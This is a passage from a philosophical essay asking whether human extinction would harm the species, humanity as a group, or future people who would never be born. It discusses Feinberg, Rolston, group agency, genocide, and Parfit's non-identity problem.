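Climate change is in one respect a hard test of construal level theory, because people have already lived through floods and heatwaves, so a video meant to make it feel closer may have little effect. Human extinction has never happened, and no video could show people its effects on their own street. Distance may therefore matter more for extinction than for climate change, but the climate studies give no reason to expect that moving the date closer would be enough to make people act. Some people already expect AI to endanger humanity within a few years, so a distant date can't be what makes the danger seem remote to them.

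## Can a species be harmed apart from its members?

Whether extinction would harm the human species as well as the people who die depends on whether a species can have interests of its own. Philosophers have mostly debated this using examples of endangered animals and plants. Shooting the last elephants would clearly harm each elephant, but whether it would also harm the species is much less clear.

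### Feinberg's argument

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that it would not. He was asking what kinds of things can have rights, and his answer rests on three premises about harm:

- Nothing can harm or benefit a thing that has no interests.
- Interests consist of wants and aims, which require at least some simple kind of belief.
- A species is a collection of animals or plants, and a collection as such has no beliefs or wants.

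It follows that poachers can harm an elephant but not the elephant species.

The premise about wants and beliefs is the most controversial. A dog wants its dinner and expects to find it in the bowl, but a tree has no wants or beliefs, so Feinberg denies that it has interests, even though it grows and can die. We say that trees need water, but we also say that cars need oil, and cars have no interests. Gardeners pinch off dead flowers so that a bush will produce new ones. We say the bush is flourishing even though the gardener is stopping it from making seeds, so Feinberg thinks "flourishing" describes our interest in flowers and not the bush's. But we also say that weeds flourish when nobody wants them, which Feinberg has to explain as irony or metaphor.

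Many environmental philosophers think his standard is too strict, because weedkiller seems bad for a dandelion whatever the gardener wants. Others doubt that anything can be good or bad for a thing without feelings. *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* (Dussault, 2018) discusses one such challenge, from the philosopher Wayne Sumner. If a dandelion can have interests without a mind, a species' lack of a mind doesn't rule out interests either. But anyone who thinks species have interests must still explain where those interests come from.

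### Collections and individuals

Feinberg's description of a species as a collection is also disputed. On the traditional view, a species is a class, like the class of triangles. Anything with the right features belongs to the class, wherever and whenever it exists. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, a particular thing with a place in history, like a river or a person. On this view, a tiger is part of its species much as a cell is part of a tiger.

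The main reason to think of a species as a historical individual rather than a class is evolution. A species can change almost any of its features over time, so no fixed list of features makes something a tiger. Tigers are related by descent. If an animal exactly like a tiger evolved on another planet, it would belong to the same class as our tigers, but it wouldn't be part of the same historical individual because it would share no ancestors with them.

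Classification can still be uncertain. Rolston (1995), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, mentions two rare mallows, one in Illinois and one in Virginia, that some botanists count as separate species and others don't. If species boundaries were only labels, botanists could change how many things can be harmed just by reclassifying plants. Rolston replies that species are as real as mountains and rivers, which also have fuzzy edges.

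Even if a species is an individual that begins, changes and ends, it doesn't follow that ending harms it. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, accept that species are individuals, but point out that rocks, Styrofoam cups and pretzels are individuals too. Such things can be destroyed without being harmed.

The same is true of a biological population, a group of one species that lives in the same area and interbreeds. The wolves of a mountain range form a population that began when the first wolves settled there and will end when the last one dies or leaves. Its members compete for the same prey and suffer the same hard winters, whereas wolves in Spain and Alaska hardly affect each other. This may make a population more likely than a species to have interests. But populations can contain smaller populations. If each has interests, a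 hunter who kills every wolf in one valley harms the wolves, the valley's population, the mountain range's population and the species, which seems like too many victims.

*How ecological collectives are morally considerable* challenges the contrast between individuals and collections, because research on the microbes in our bodies suggests that each human being is also an ecological collective. This is a good reply to the view that nothing made of many organisms can have interests. It doesn't show that a population has interests, because a population, unlike a human being, has no mind.

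### Rolston's lineages

Rolston rejects both Feinberg's requirement of a mind and his description of a species as a mere collection. He thinks of a species as a lineage that maintains a form of life. Each plant, for example, inherits a way of living, follows it for a few years and passes it on to its offspring. Just as the plant resists death, the species resists extinction by reproducing with enough variation to adapt to a changing world. Both therefore preserve an identity, but Rolston thinks the species matters more than the individual because the lineage lasts for millennia.

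One of Rolston's examples is *Rhododendron chapmanii*, an endangered shrub from the southeastern United States. When one shrub dies, another replaces it, and the species needs this turnover to adapt. But the death of the last shrub ends the lineage, along with everything that might have evolved from it. Rolston calls this "superkilling" because it kills a kind as well as its members.

He is right that ending a lineage is a different sort of event from killing a plant, but this doesn't show that the lineage is a victim. Burning the last copy of a novel is also very different from burning one copy out of a million, because it destroys the novel itself, but nobody thinks the novel had an interest in surviving.

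A species also probably does not defend itself the way a plant does. In a drought, a shrub's leaves close their pores, which saves water for the whole plant. When a species of shrub becomes rare, nothing comparable coordinates the remaining shrubs to rebuild its numbers. Each shrub keeps making seeds, so the species' defence against extinction may be no more than the sum of what its members do.

Rolston recognizes that the idea of harm is hard to apply to species. He writes that species as such "cannot be directly helped or hurt", though he later says that endangered species have "their own welfare". Most of his argument is about the value of lineages, and that part could be right even if lineages cannot be harmed.

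He also compares natural extinction to death from natural causes, and extinction caused by humans to murder. After natural extinctions, other species usually take over, whereas he thinks humans close off future evolution. This may explain why it is wrong for humans to wipe out a species, but it can't show whether the species is worse off. A man killed by lightning loses as much as a man killed by a burglar. Rolston partly accepts this, since he calls natural extinction "harmful to a species" though seldom bad for nature as a whole. By his figures, 98% of the species that have ever lived are extinct. Some gradually evolved into new species, and it is unclear whether that harmed them or was the best thing that could have happened to them.

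### Johnson's living species

The philosopher Lawrence Johnson claims more directly that species have interests. He developed his argument in a 1991 book and applied it to future generations in 2003, and Sandler and Crane describe it. Johnson says that a species is a living individual, and that every living thing is an ongoing process with an interest in whatever helps it function coherently and effectively as the particular process it is. He concludes that Homo sapiens has interests that aren't just the sum of individual people's interests.

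Johnson defines a living thing as a process that takes in energy from outside and uses feedback to keep itself organised and roughly in balance with its surroundings. It can change, as a child does while growing up, as long as it stays within a favourable range. He thinks species fit this description as well as organisms do.

Johnson also responds to Feinberg's view that having interests requires a mind, arguing that people can have interests they are never aware of. A woman who has never heard of her pancreas still has an interest in its working. Johnson adds that consciousness evolved to serve our interests, so our interests don't come from being conscious.

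If Johnson is right, human extinction would harm Homo sapiens, which already exists, unlike people who are never born. Later generations would be the species' future parts, so extinction would harm it much as an early death harms a young man who never gets to be old. Johnson thinks respect for future generations can be justified only in this way, if at all.

### What would be good for a species?

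Sandler and Crane doubt that species are alive in the sense Johnson needs. An organism's parts depend on each other so closely that a person dies within minutes if her heart stops, whereas a species can lose a distant population without any effect on the rest. A species' gene pool can also change without limit, and some species transform their surroundings instead of staying in balance with them. A looser definition of life could include species, but then it would no longer be obvious that everything alive has interests.

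Sandler and Crane also conclude that if a species has interests, the most plausible ones are a large population, a long existence and the ability to adapt. Keeping its present features can't be among them, because a species that never changes is likely to die out when its environment changes.

*Ecological Intervention in Defense of Species* (2007) asks whether it would be better for a species to have 500 members in zoos or 50 struggling members in the wild. If only numbers count, the zoos are the better option. Rolston would disagree, because he thinks zoos only lock up a collection of animals and cut the species off from its habitat. This is a disagreement about what it means for a species to do well, whereas vets who disagree about how to treat a sick dog still agree on what it means for the dog to recover. The essay suggests that if species have any interest, it is most likely in not becoming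 extinct.

Even if a species can be harmed, that harm might not matter morally. Showing that an oak tree has interests would not show that its owner should care about them. Johnson speculates that indifference to humanity's future is a sign of an unhealthy character. Sandler and Crane reply that a general respect for life gives no special place to Homo sapiens. If future people mattered only as parts of a living species, every future bacterium and stinging nettle would matter just as much, and there would be vastly more of them.

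A species' interest in numbers, survival and adaptability would also not depend on how good its members' lives are. By those standards, Homo sapiens would do better with 20 billion people living in misery for a million years than with 2 billion living happily for half as long. Such an interest would therefore give no reason to want later generations to live well.

The philosopher Ian Smith has since defended a simpler account, in which a species flourishes when its members keep reproducing successfully and it is safe from extinction. On this account, a species doesn't have to be a living thing like an organism, but Smith still has to explain why these conditions are good for the species and not just facts about it.

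### Selection at the level of the species

The philosopher John Basl offers a more exact test of whether something has a good of its own. As Dunnington explains in a review of Basl's 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, the test depends on natural selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is what a heart is for. Dandelions likewise exist because their ancestors were good at surviving and reproducing. Surviving and reproducing are therefore a dandelion's goals, and whatever helps it achieve them is good for it, even if it has no wants or beliefs.

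Basl, in *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism*, gives two conditions that such goals must meet. They must be a matter of objective fact rather than of what humans happen to care about, since otherwise we could credit a species with any goals we liked. They must also not reduce to the goals of something else, because then they might really belong to the species' members.

Natural selection usually favours some members of a species over others. If snails with thick shells survive more often, the species ends up with thicker shells, but thick shells are good for the individual snails. For a species to have goals, selection would have to favour some species over others because of a feature of the whole species. For example, snail species that live along an entire coast might split into new species more often, and die out less often, than those that live in a single bay. If many snail species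 are widespread today because a wide range helped their ancestral species leave more descendant species, a wide range could be good for a species in Basl's sense.

According to Dunnington, Basl thinks that natural selection acts on some groups of organisms, but rarely on whole species and never on ecosystems. A population that outcompeted its neighbours because its members cooperated might therefore have a good of its own even if its species had none. Most species would have no good of their own, including many that conservationists most want to save. Dunnington suggests that a religious believer could avoid this result by holding that God selected each species for a purpose.

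Some philosophers attribute a system's goals to its organisation instead of to selection. On their view, a system has goals if the activity of its parts keeps it going. Basl notes that they readily accept that some collectives could meet this standard. An ant colony looks like a good candidate, because its workers feed the queen and the queen produces more workers, but a species scattered over three continents does not.

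Basl's test also implies, oddly, that artefacts have a welfare. People select corkscrews for pulling corks, so a corkscrew has a goal, and rust is bad for it. Basl accepts this and concludes that having a welfare doesn't by itself give a thing any moral claim on us. On his account, the few species that have goals of their own can be harmed, but that alone gives us no moral reason to prevent the harm.

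### Killing healthy animals to save a population

A cull can be good for a population and bad for many of its members. Suppose 1,000 deer live on an island with enough food for 600. If wardens shoot 400 healthy deer, the rest will survive. If they do nothing, the herd will strip the island bare and 950 will starve, leaving too few to recover. The cull saves the population, but it also means 550 fewer deaths, so somebody who cared only about individual deer could support it.

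To separate the population from its members, suppose a spreading infection makes deer sterile but doesn't otherwise hurt them. The wardens can save the population only by shooting all 700 deer in the infected half of the island, so that the other 300 can go on breeding. If they do nothing, all 1,000 will live out their natural lives, and then there will be no more deer. This resembles the sterility version of Schubert's experiment, except that preventing extinction requires killing.

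If these are the last deer of their species, Rolston has a reason to favour the cull, because he thinks protecting a species matters more than protecting its individual members. Johnson would count the species' interest in continuing, but he offers no rule for weighing it against the lives of 700 deer. Feinberg could accept the cull too. He thinks that we may normally kill individual animals if we do it humanely and for a good reason, and that we owe it to future people to protect threatened species. So someone could order the cull without believing that extinction harms the species.

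*Ecological Intervention in Defense of Species* discusses another way to count the harm, the philosopher Claudia Card's proposal that extinction harms the members of a species in special ways, for example when the last animals have no others of their kind to live with. The last deer on the island might well suffer from this, but probably not enough to justify shooting 700 others. The idea also works better for gorillas than for mangroves, because mangroves don't feel the lack of company.

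Now suppose that thousands of deer of the same species live on the mainland. Most of the case for shooting the 700 seems to disappear, although the island population would end just as completely. If the population had an interest in surviving, the mainland deer wouldn't make its loss any smaller, just as a man's death is no less bad for him because billions of other people are alive. But the world would lose less. This suggests that people who would order the cull only when the deer are rare care about the value of the species rather than any interest of the population.

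The case of harmful species supports the same conclusion. Some scientists want to eradicate the mosquitoes that spread malaria. If a species has interests, eradication harms it, and that harm is regrettable even if saving human lives justifies it. Rolston's view allows for such regret, because he thinks the duty to protect a species still exists when the need to control pests or disease overrides it. Somebody who sees nothing to regret probably cares about the species' value rather than its interests. Doing harm may lower a species' value, but it wouldn't remove any interests the species had, just as a burglar still has interests however much trouble he causes.

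### Loss without harm

Someone who burns a Rembrandt destroys a great work of art and harms the people who would have enjoyed it. The painting itself isn't worse off, because it had no interest in being preserved. Feinberg makes the same point about the Taj Mahal, which we ought to look after, but not for its own sake. *Ecological Intervention in Defense of Species* suggests that the loss of the mountain gorillas might be comparable, in cultural terms, to the Taliban's destruction of the ancient Buddhist statues at Bamiyan.

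A person can believe that extinction is bad while denying that species have interests. Extinction may be bad because it involves killing the species' members, or because it deprives people of something they need or enjoy. The species may also have final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. In that case its disappearance makes the world worse even if nobody is worse off.

Rolston gives the example of the tidal shore beggar's-tick, an endangered plant that looks much like its relatives, which are common weeds with seeds that stick to people's clothes. He doubts that it is useful to us and remarks that, as far as humans are concerned, its extinction might be "good riddance". Feinberg's duty to future people gives us at most a weak reason to save a plant that hardly anyone would miss, but if the plant has final value, we have a reason to save it whether or not people would miss it.

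It is harder to show that a species has value. Some people say that carelessly wiping one out is wrong simply because only a vandal would do it. Rolston replies that it wouldn't be vandalism if the species were worthless, so the argument already assumes that the species has value. But smashing a statue is also vandalism, even if the statue has value only because people love it. Sandler has since argued that species can have final value when people actually value them for their own sake, which leaves the beggar's-tick with little protection if nobody cares about it. The philosopher Brendan Cline emphasises the irreplaceable designs that evolution has produced. These are a powerful reason to save an elephant, but a weaker reason to save a weed that shares most of its design with plants growing all over the United States.

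Some people have proposed bringing back extinct species from their DNA. If a species is a historical individual, the resulting animals would start a new lineage rather than continue the old one, just as a perfect copy of a burnt Rembrandt isn't the painting that burned. A herd of recreated mammoths therefore couldn't make up for any harm to the original species. But it could restore some of the lost value, since people could see mammoths again and the animals could graze the tundra as the original mammoths did. How much it restored would depend on whether mammoths were valuable for what they were like or for their unbroken history.

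The same distinction helps to interpret Schubert's zebra question. Participants who found the extinction of zebras uniquely bad could have thought that a world without zebras would lack something valuable, without believing that the species had interests. Likewise, someone who thinks humanity has final value can believe that its extinction would be worse than the deaths alone, while denying that Homo sapiens has interests.

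## Can a people, or humanity as a whole, be harmed apart from its members?

Unlike a species of deer, some human groups can adopt plans, sign contracts and teach their history to their young. So even if Homo sapiens has no biological interests of its own, a nation or humanity as a whole might have other interests.

When people say that something harmed a group, they can mean three things. It may have harmed many of the members, as a heatwave harms a city's elderly residents. It may have harmed them because they belong to the group, as a law barring Jews from the professions does. Or it may have harmed the group itself, as a victim in addition to its members. Humanity would be a victim of its own extinction only in the third sense.

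### Victims nobody can name

Suppose a factory releases a pollutant that gives each of 50 million people an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying of cancer. On average, that means 50 deaths, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 30 and 70. Nobody can say in advance who will die. If thousands of people in the area die of the same cancer every year anyway, doctors may never find out which deaths the factory caused.

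The pollutant harmed 50 people, and the population is not an additional victim. A newspaper would probably report that the population had been harmed, because it couldn't name the 50. If doctors could somehow identify them, the newspaper could print a complete list of those harmed. The pollutant may also have wronged everyone else by putting them at risk, but they too are individual people.

Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, quotes Wayne Sumner's statement of this view: "Collectivities have no interests to be promoted beyond those of individuals." Wiland finds it plausible that a loose group, such as the people waiting outside a Walmart for it to open, can't itself be better or worse off, even though each person in it can.

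Economists calculate a population's well-being from how well each person is doing. Wiland discusses two methods, taken from the philosopher Ben Bradley, and neither works well. Adding up everyone's well-being can rank a billion extremely happy people below a much larger number who are barely happy. Averaging can rank 99 unhappy people and one ecstatic person above 100 moderately happy people. Averages are especially unhelpful for extinction, because there is no average once everyone is dead. Such formulas may be useful for comparing countries, but they only summarise how individual people are doing.

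### Harm that comes with membership

The philosopher Larry May argued that an attack on some members of a group can harm all of them, because the others may feel strong empathy for the victims and could just as easily have been attacked themselves. Wiland doubts both explanations. An outsider can feel just as much empathy. And if somebody murders a tourist for being American, other Americans could have been the victim, but that doesn't mean the murderer harmed them.

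Wiland allows that the answer might be different if such murders were common. That seems right, because people who have to hide their religion or stay at home after dark have lost something even if nobody attacks them. Wiland also agrees with May that we can't understand what many South Africans suffered in the 1980s without mentioning the groups they belonged to.

But having to mention a group to describe a harm doesn't mean the group itself is harmed. Wiland gives the example of a woman whose life is better because she plays baseball. She can't play without a team, so her well-being depends on facts about a group. It doesn't follow that the team has any well-being, or that she would be worse off if it did badly.

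### Groups that make decisions

Organised groups have a stronger claim to interests of their own. List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, argue that some groups really are agents, over and above the people in them. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, says an agent must have some representation of how things are, have goals, and act on its surroundings to achieve them. Companies, courts, universities and states can all do this.

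List uses a well-known example to show that what a court believes can't always be just shorthand for what its judges believe. Three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. She is liable only if she did what she is accused of, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did she do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
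| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is she liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on each of the first three questions and draws the conclusion that follows, it will find her liable, although every judge thinks she isn't. The court could vote on liability directly instead, but then its verdict would contradict its answers to the other questions. A group that wants consistent views must sometimes depart from what most of its members think.

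If a group can have goals of its own, events can frustrate them. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, imagines a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. The employees and shareholders are better off, but the company has lost money and seems worse off, which is the reverse of the pollution case.

Takahashi argues that most theories of well-being imply that organised groups can have well-being. If well-being means getting what you want, a company that wants profits has it when it makes them. If well-being includes achievement, a charity can achieve things too.

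This may only show that the theories need tightening. List says that even a thermostat can be interpreted as having a goal and acting on it. If a window stays open all winter, the thermostat will fail to reach its goal, but nobody thinks this is bad for the thermostat.

### The individualist reply

Normative individualism is the view that only individuals matter in the end, and that groups matter because of what they do for individuals. *Social groups and normative individualism* mentions two worries about giving groups a moral standing of their own. One is that it seems strange to say a group suffers injustice beyond any injustice to individuals. The other is that giving groups this standing can lump together people whose interests and experiences are very different.

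List is an individualist in this sense, even though he thinks a company can be responsible for what it does. He would give companies rights only where this serves people or perhaps animals, because he thinks nothing matters for its own sake unless it is conscious or could be, and companies are not conscious. According to List, consciousness seems to need enormous amounts of internal feedback, as in the human cortex, and organisations don't have it. He makes a possible exception for a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which each person in China acts as one neuron in a giant brain.

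Takahashi replies that consciousness may not be necessary for well-being. He imagines Ian, who lives for 75 years but spends 60 of them in a vegetative state, without the capacity for consciousness. We can still say that Ian's life as a whole went badly for him. Takahashi suggests a weaker rule, under which a thing can have well-being if one of its parts does. An apple is red because its skin is red, and perhaps a university can have well-being because its members do.

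But Ian is conscious for 15 years, whereas a university is never conscious. Also, not all properties pass from parts to wholes the way redness does, since a choir of eight-year-olds isn't eight years old. Takahashi offers his rule only as a minimum requirement, so we would still need a reason to think any particular group has well-being.

Individualists also have to explain why we seem to owe things to organisations. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, describe a successful lawyer who grew up in an orphanage that is now short of money. The lawyer seems to owe the orphanage some help, even if everyone who worked there has since left, and sending flowers to the retired staff wouldn't meet that obligation. But we don't owe organisations everything we owe people, since Goldman Sachs has no right to vote and a judge who breaks up Standard Oil does nothing like killing a person.

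Lovett and Riedener explain this uneven pattern by saying that people have an interest in taking part in groups that succeed at what they do. To respect that interest, we have to keep our promises to organisations and show them gratitude as if they had claims on us, although only their members do. This account explains our ordinary judgements better than the idea that we owe everything to particular employees, and it doesn't require a company to have a welfare of its own. It also suggests that when an organisation ends, we should ask what its members have lost.

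### Genocide

Genocide is the hardest case for individualists, because it seems to be a crime against a people and not just against many individuals. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer, began campaigning in the 1930s for a treaty against the destruction of peoples. He was outraged that international law criminalized piracy but not the slaughter of the Armenians in 1915. He coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and the United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention four years later.

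The Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. It lists five kinds of act that are genocide if somebody commits them intending to destroy such a group, "in whole or in part", as such:

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- preventing births within the group
- forcibly transferring its children to another group

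The words "as such" describe what the perpetrators intend. They don't establish that the group itself is a victim, because a person can intend to destroy something that has no interests. An arsonist may want to destroy a chapel as such, and not merely to claim the insurance, but his intention doesn't make the chapel any worse off. Card (2003) says in *Genocide and Social Death* that some scholars would leave the words out, because they think it makes no moral difference whether someone destroys a group as such or simply destroys it deliberately.

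The ban on transferring children is better evidence that the law protects something beyond individual lives. If a government took every child from a small people and raised them in another culture, that people would be gone in two generations, even though nobody had been killed.

Card argues that genocide harms individual victims, because they belong to a group, in a way that other crimes don't cover. Her account doesn't treat the group as an additional victim. People's lives get much of their meaning from relationships with family, neighbours, ancestors and descendants, and from the language and customs they share. Card calls this social vitality and its loss social death, a term she takes from Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. Parents whose children the state has taken away lose the chance to pass on their language and customs, even if the children settle happily into their new homes.

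In a later lecture, Card granted that a group can suffer social death, but said that it matters morally because individuals suffer it. In *Environmental Atrocities and Non-Sentient Life*, she argued that people may be able to do intolerable harm even to plants, species and ecosystems. So her focus on individuals in genocide doesn't depend on the view that things without minds can't be harmed.

The philosopher Laurence Thomas disagreed with Card, arguing that the Holocaust did not cut Jews off from Judaism, because its central traditions survived. Card replied that we should ask what happened to individual Jews. Many survivors had lost their entire family and village, and some children whom Christians had hidden learned only much later, if ever, that they were Jewish. The survival of Jewish life in New York could not restore what any of them had lost.

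*Social death and the loss of a 'world'* draws on interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan, and finds that Card's idea of social death helps explain how deeply genocide harmed them. The interviewees had moved to Britain or the United States, so some of their losses may have come from exile. We also can't establish from survivors' accounts of their own losses whether their people was a separate victim.

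Card's account is less convincing when the killers leave no survivors. In Eastern Europe, German killing squads slaughtered whole villages without warning. Card argues that even these villagers suffered social death, because the killers took away their control over what mattered most to them and their chance to mourn. But most of them lived only very briefly after losing those things, so that loss can hardly be the main evil. Card's remark that some vital interests can outlive us is more helpful. A grandmother who has spent years teaching children a dialect that only her village speaks has a stake in what happens to it after her death. If events after we die can harm us, which philosophers dispute, whoever kills the children harms her too, even if she dies first.

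A people could also end without any such harm. Suppose the young people of a fishing community move to the cities, marry outsiders and raise their children in another language. Nobody forces them, the old people give their blessing, and after a century no one identifies as a member of the community. Many of us would regret this, but it is hard to say that anyone was worse off for it. Yet if the community had an interest in surviving, its peaceful end should have harmed it as much as a violent one. This suggests that the victims of genocide are the people whose lives and communities it destroys. Apart from their losses, the end of a people seems more like the loss of something valuable than an injury.

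### The Havasupai and their blood

A dispute over genetic research in Arizona shows all three senses of harm on a smaller scale. The Havasupai, a Native American tribe who live in and around the Grand Canyon, have high rates of diabetes. In the 1990s, members gave blood to Arizona State University researchers, believing it was for diabetes research. Scientists also used the samples to study mental illness, inbreeding and where the tribe's ancestors had come from. The researchers said the consent form allowed wider uses. The dispute went to court, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and to return the blood.

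The donors had a complaint as individuals, because scientists had used their blood in ways they said they never agreed to. Members who gave no blood could also complain, because the research harmed them as members of the Havasupai tribe. A study that links the tribe with inbreeding can embarrass everyone in it, and the research on migration contradicted the tribe's traditional account of its origins.

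The tribe also has a government, so it could have a complaint of its own. We can separate this complaint from the others by imagining that every donor had understood and approved all the research, but the tribal council had refused permission. Many people would think that researchers who went ahead had wronged the tribe, even though they had respected each donor's wishes. Lovett and Riedener could explain this by saying that the members have an interest in governing themselves, and that an outsider who ignores their council damages that interest. That explanation seems to cover everything the tribe could reasonably complain about.

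### Humanity as a victim

Humanity is much less organised than the Havasupai, and no council decides for everybody. List describes an accidental stampede in a town centre and says the pedestrians are too amorphous a group to be responsible for it. Humanity is not an agent in List's sense, although its members have more in common than the pedestrians do, since they trade with one another and share their science. The World Health Organization and national governments, which are agents in that sense, ran the campaign that wiped out smallpox. The United Nations comes closest to speaking for everyone, but governments could dissolve it without ending humanity. Takahashi defends group well-being only for organised groups and takes no position on the rest.

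Suppose that a world government takes office in 2100. If humanity needs a common decision procedure to have interests, extinction would harm humanity as a whole in 2101 but not in 2099. It is hard to believe that the badness of extinction depends on whether there is a world government.

Extinction would also end every state, university and church. If organisations have interests, extinction would harm these too. But humanity is not an organisation, so this would not show that extinction harms humanity itself.

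Culture may be a better basis than agency for the claim that humanity itself can be harmed. If humanity died out slowly, for example because everyone became sterile, the last generation would suffer something like social death. Teachers would have no pupils, and nobody would inherit the songs or the family farm. Survivors of a genocide sometimes make a life in another culture, but the last human beings would have no other culture to join. If everyone died at once, hardly anyone would have time to experience this, but people would still lose any stake they had in projects they hoped others would finish. However, these are all harms to individual people, so they don't show that humanity can be harmed apart from its members.

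Someone who believes that extinction would harm humanity itself therefore has several things to show:

- what humanity is, if it is more than all the people who live at one time or another
- what is good for it, and how this can differ from what is good for people
- why ending would be bad for it, when the end of a company or a peaceful community need not be
- why the harm matters morally, once we have counted every harm to people

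Wiland suggests one way harm to a group might matter to its members. In college cross-country races, only a team's five fastest runners count towards its score. He imagines the sixth runners of two teams, who finish in the same time and are equally pleased with the result. He finds it plausible that the one on the winning team is still better off because her team did well. If so, each of us might be worse off for belonging to a humanity that failed. But Wiland admits that others may judge the race differently. Humanity also differs from a cross-country team because people don't choose to join it and it has no agreed aim.

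In most catastrophes, the claim that humanity itself is harmed adds little. A war that killed everyone would kill eight billion people who wanted to live, which is reason enough to prevent it. If "harm to humanity" is just another name for those deaths, counting it as a separate harm would count the deaths twice.

The claim matters most when no living person loses anything. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, machines look after the last generation, and everyone dies content in old age. If this harms anyone, it must harm either humanity itself or the people who would otherwise have been born.

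## Can people who do not yet exist be harmed?

If humanity ends because everyone peacefully decides against having children, the other possible victims are the people who would have been born. They belong to what we loosely call "future generations", which includes three groups: children alive now who will still be here in 2090, people who don't exist yet but will exist whatever we do, and people who will exist only if we make certain choices.

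We can obviously harm children who are alive now. If a company poisons a river and a two-year-old who drinks from it gets cancer at 50, the company has harmed her.

We can clearly harm people who don't exist yet but will exist whatever we do. Suppose a man buries a bomb under a playground, and 20 years later it kills a six-year-old girl. Her parents would have had her anyway, so without the bomb she would have lived. The man harmed her even though she didn't exist when he buried it, because she existed when it exploded. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a milder case from the philosopher David Heyd, in which somebody buries glass in a wood and it hurts a neighbour's child born later. Someone who discounts later deaths might give the girl's death less weight, but would still have to agree that the man harmed her.

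The difficulty begins with people whose existence depends on what we choose.

### How a policy can leave nobody worse off

Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had waited a few months to conceive, they would have had a different child, as different from you as a sibling. Even a delay of a few seconds would probably have let another sperm reach the egg first. Anything that changes whom people meet, or when they conceive, therefore changes who exists later. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

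In Parfit's best-known example, a community must decide whether to conserve its natural resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people will live slightly better for the next two centuries, and then much worse. He assumes that even these later lives will be worth living. People would have different jobs, homes and partners under each policy, so after two centuries the two populations would be made up of entirely different people.

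Ana, a hypothetical person born 250 years after the community chooses Depletion, is often ill and short of fuel but glad to be alive. She can't complain that Conservation would have given her a better life, because under Conservation she would never have existed. The same is true of everyone else in her generation, and the people who lived before the resources ran out gained from the policy. Depletion seems to have made nobody worse off, yet it seems wrong. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

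The puzzle comes from four premises:

- The people who suffer the effects of Depletion would not have existed under Conservation.
- Their lives are worth living, so existing is not worse for them than never existing.
- A policy harms people only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- A policy is wrong only if it harms somebody.

The last premise applies the person-affecting view to choices. If all four premises are true, choosing Depletion isn't wrong, so anyone who thinks it is wrong has to reject at least one of them.

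Courts have faced a version of this problem in cases where a doctor negligently fails to warn a couple that a child they conceive may have a serious genetic disorder, and the child later sues. With the warning, the couple might have had a different, healthier child, but the child who sued would not exist. Most courts have rejected such claims because negligence law requires the child to be worse off than they would have been without the negligence.

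The philosopher Melinda Roberts, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, challenges how people use the first premise. She argues that before the community chose, Ana had almost no chance of existing under either policy, but physics did not rule out the same conceptions under Conservation, so Ana could have existed and been better off. This argument relies on what could have happened rather than what would have happened. But under Conservation, somebody else would almost certainly have been born instead, and it is hard to see why a remote possibility of a better life gives Ana a complaint.

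Her argument also doesn't help with another of Parfit's examples, in which a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, the child will have a bad start in life. If she waited several years, she would have a different child from a different egg, so waiting couldn't realistically give this child a better start.

### Harm without being worse off

Some philosophers keep the idea that Depletion is wrong because it harms people, but reject the comparative definition of harm. Seana Shiffrin imagines somebody dropping gold bars from the sky as gifts. If one hits you on the head, it harms you, even if the gold is worth so much that you are better off overall. Elizabeth Harman argues that an act harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or disability. On this account, Depletion harms Ana if it causes her illness, even though she would otherwise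 never have existed.

This fits the way most of us would describe Ana's illness. But every life contains some pain and ends in death, so on Harman's account anyone who has a child seems to harm that child. The account must also explain why ordinary parents do nothing wrong. Perhaps they have a good enough reason to have children, whereas a community that could have conserved its resources has no comparable excuse.

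Lukas Meyer and Eduardo Rivera-López avoid this difficulty by setting a threshold. They say that we can harm people by bringing them into lives below an acceptable standard, even if those lives are worth living. If quality of life is scored from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 50, Depletion harms people who score 40 under that policy. A child whose life scores 70 has suffered no such harm, despite the usual illnesses and disappointments.

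The obvious objection is that nobody knows where to set the threshold. A high one would mean that many poor parents harm their children by having them, and a low one would excuse a great deal of depletion. Wherever we set the threshold, wasting resources can also seem wrong when nobody falls below it. For example, people might score 60 under Depletion, which is above the threshold, when Conservation would have produced different people who score 95.

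James Woodward argues that we can violate people's rights without making them worse off. In one of his examples, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still wronged him. In the same way, if Ana has a right to clean water, Depletion could violate that right even though she would not exist without it.

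Parfit replied that people who are glad to be alive may in effect waive such a right. A surgeon who cuts open an unconscious patient to save her life doesn't wrong her, because we can assume she would agree. We have no reason to think Smith would waive his right, since the agent knew nothing about the crash and was simply discriminating against him. Ana's case is less clear, because the damage to her world comes with the only life she could have had.

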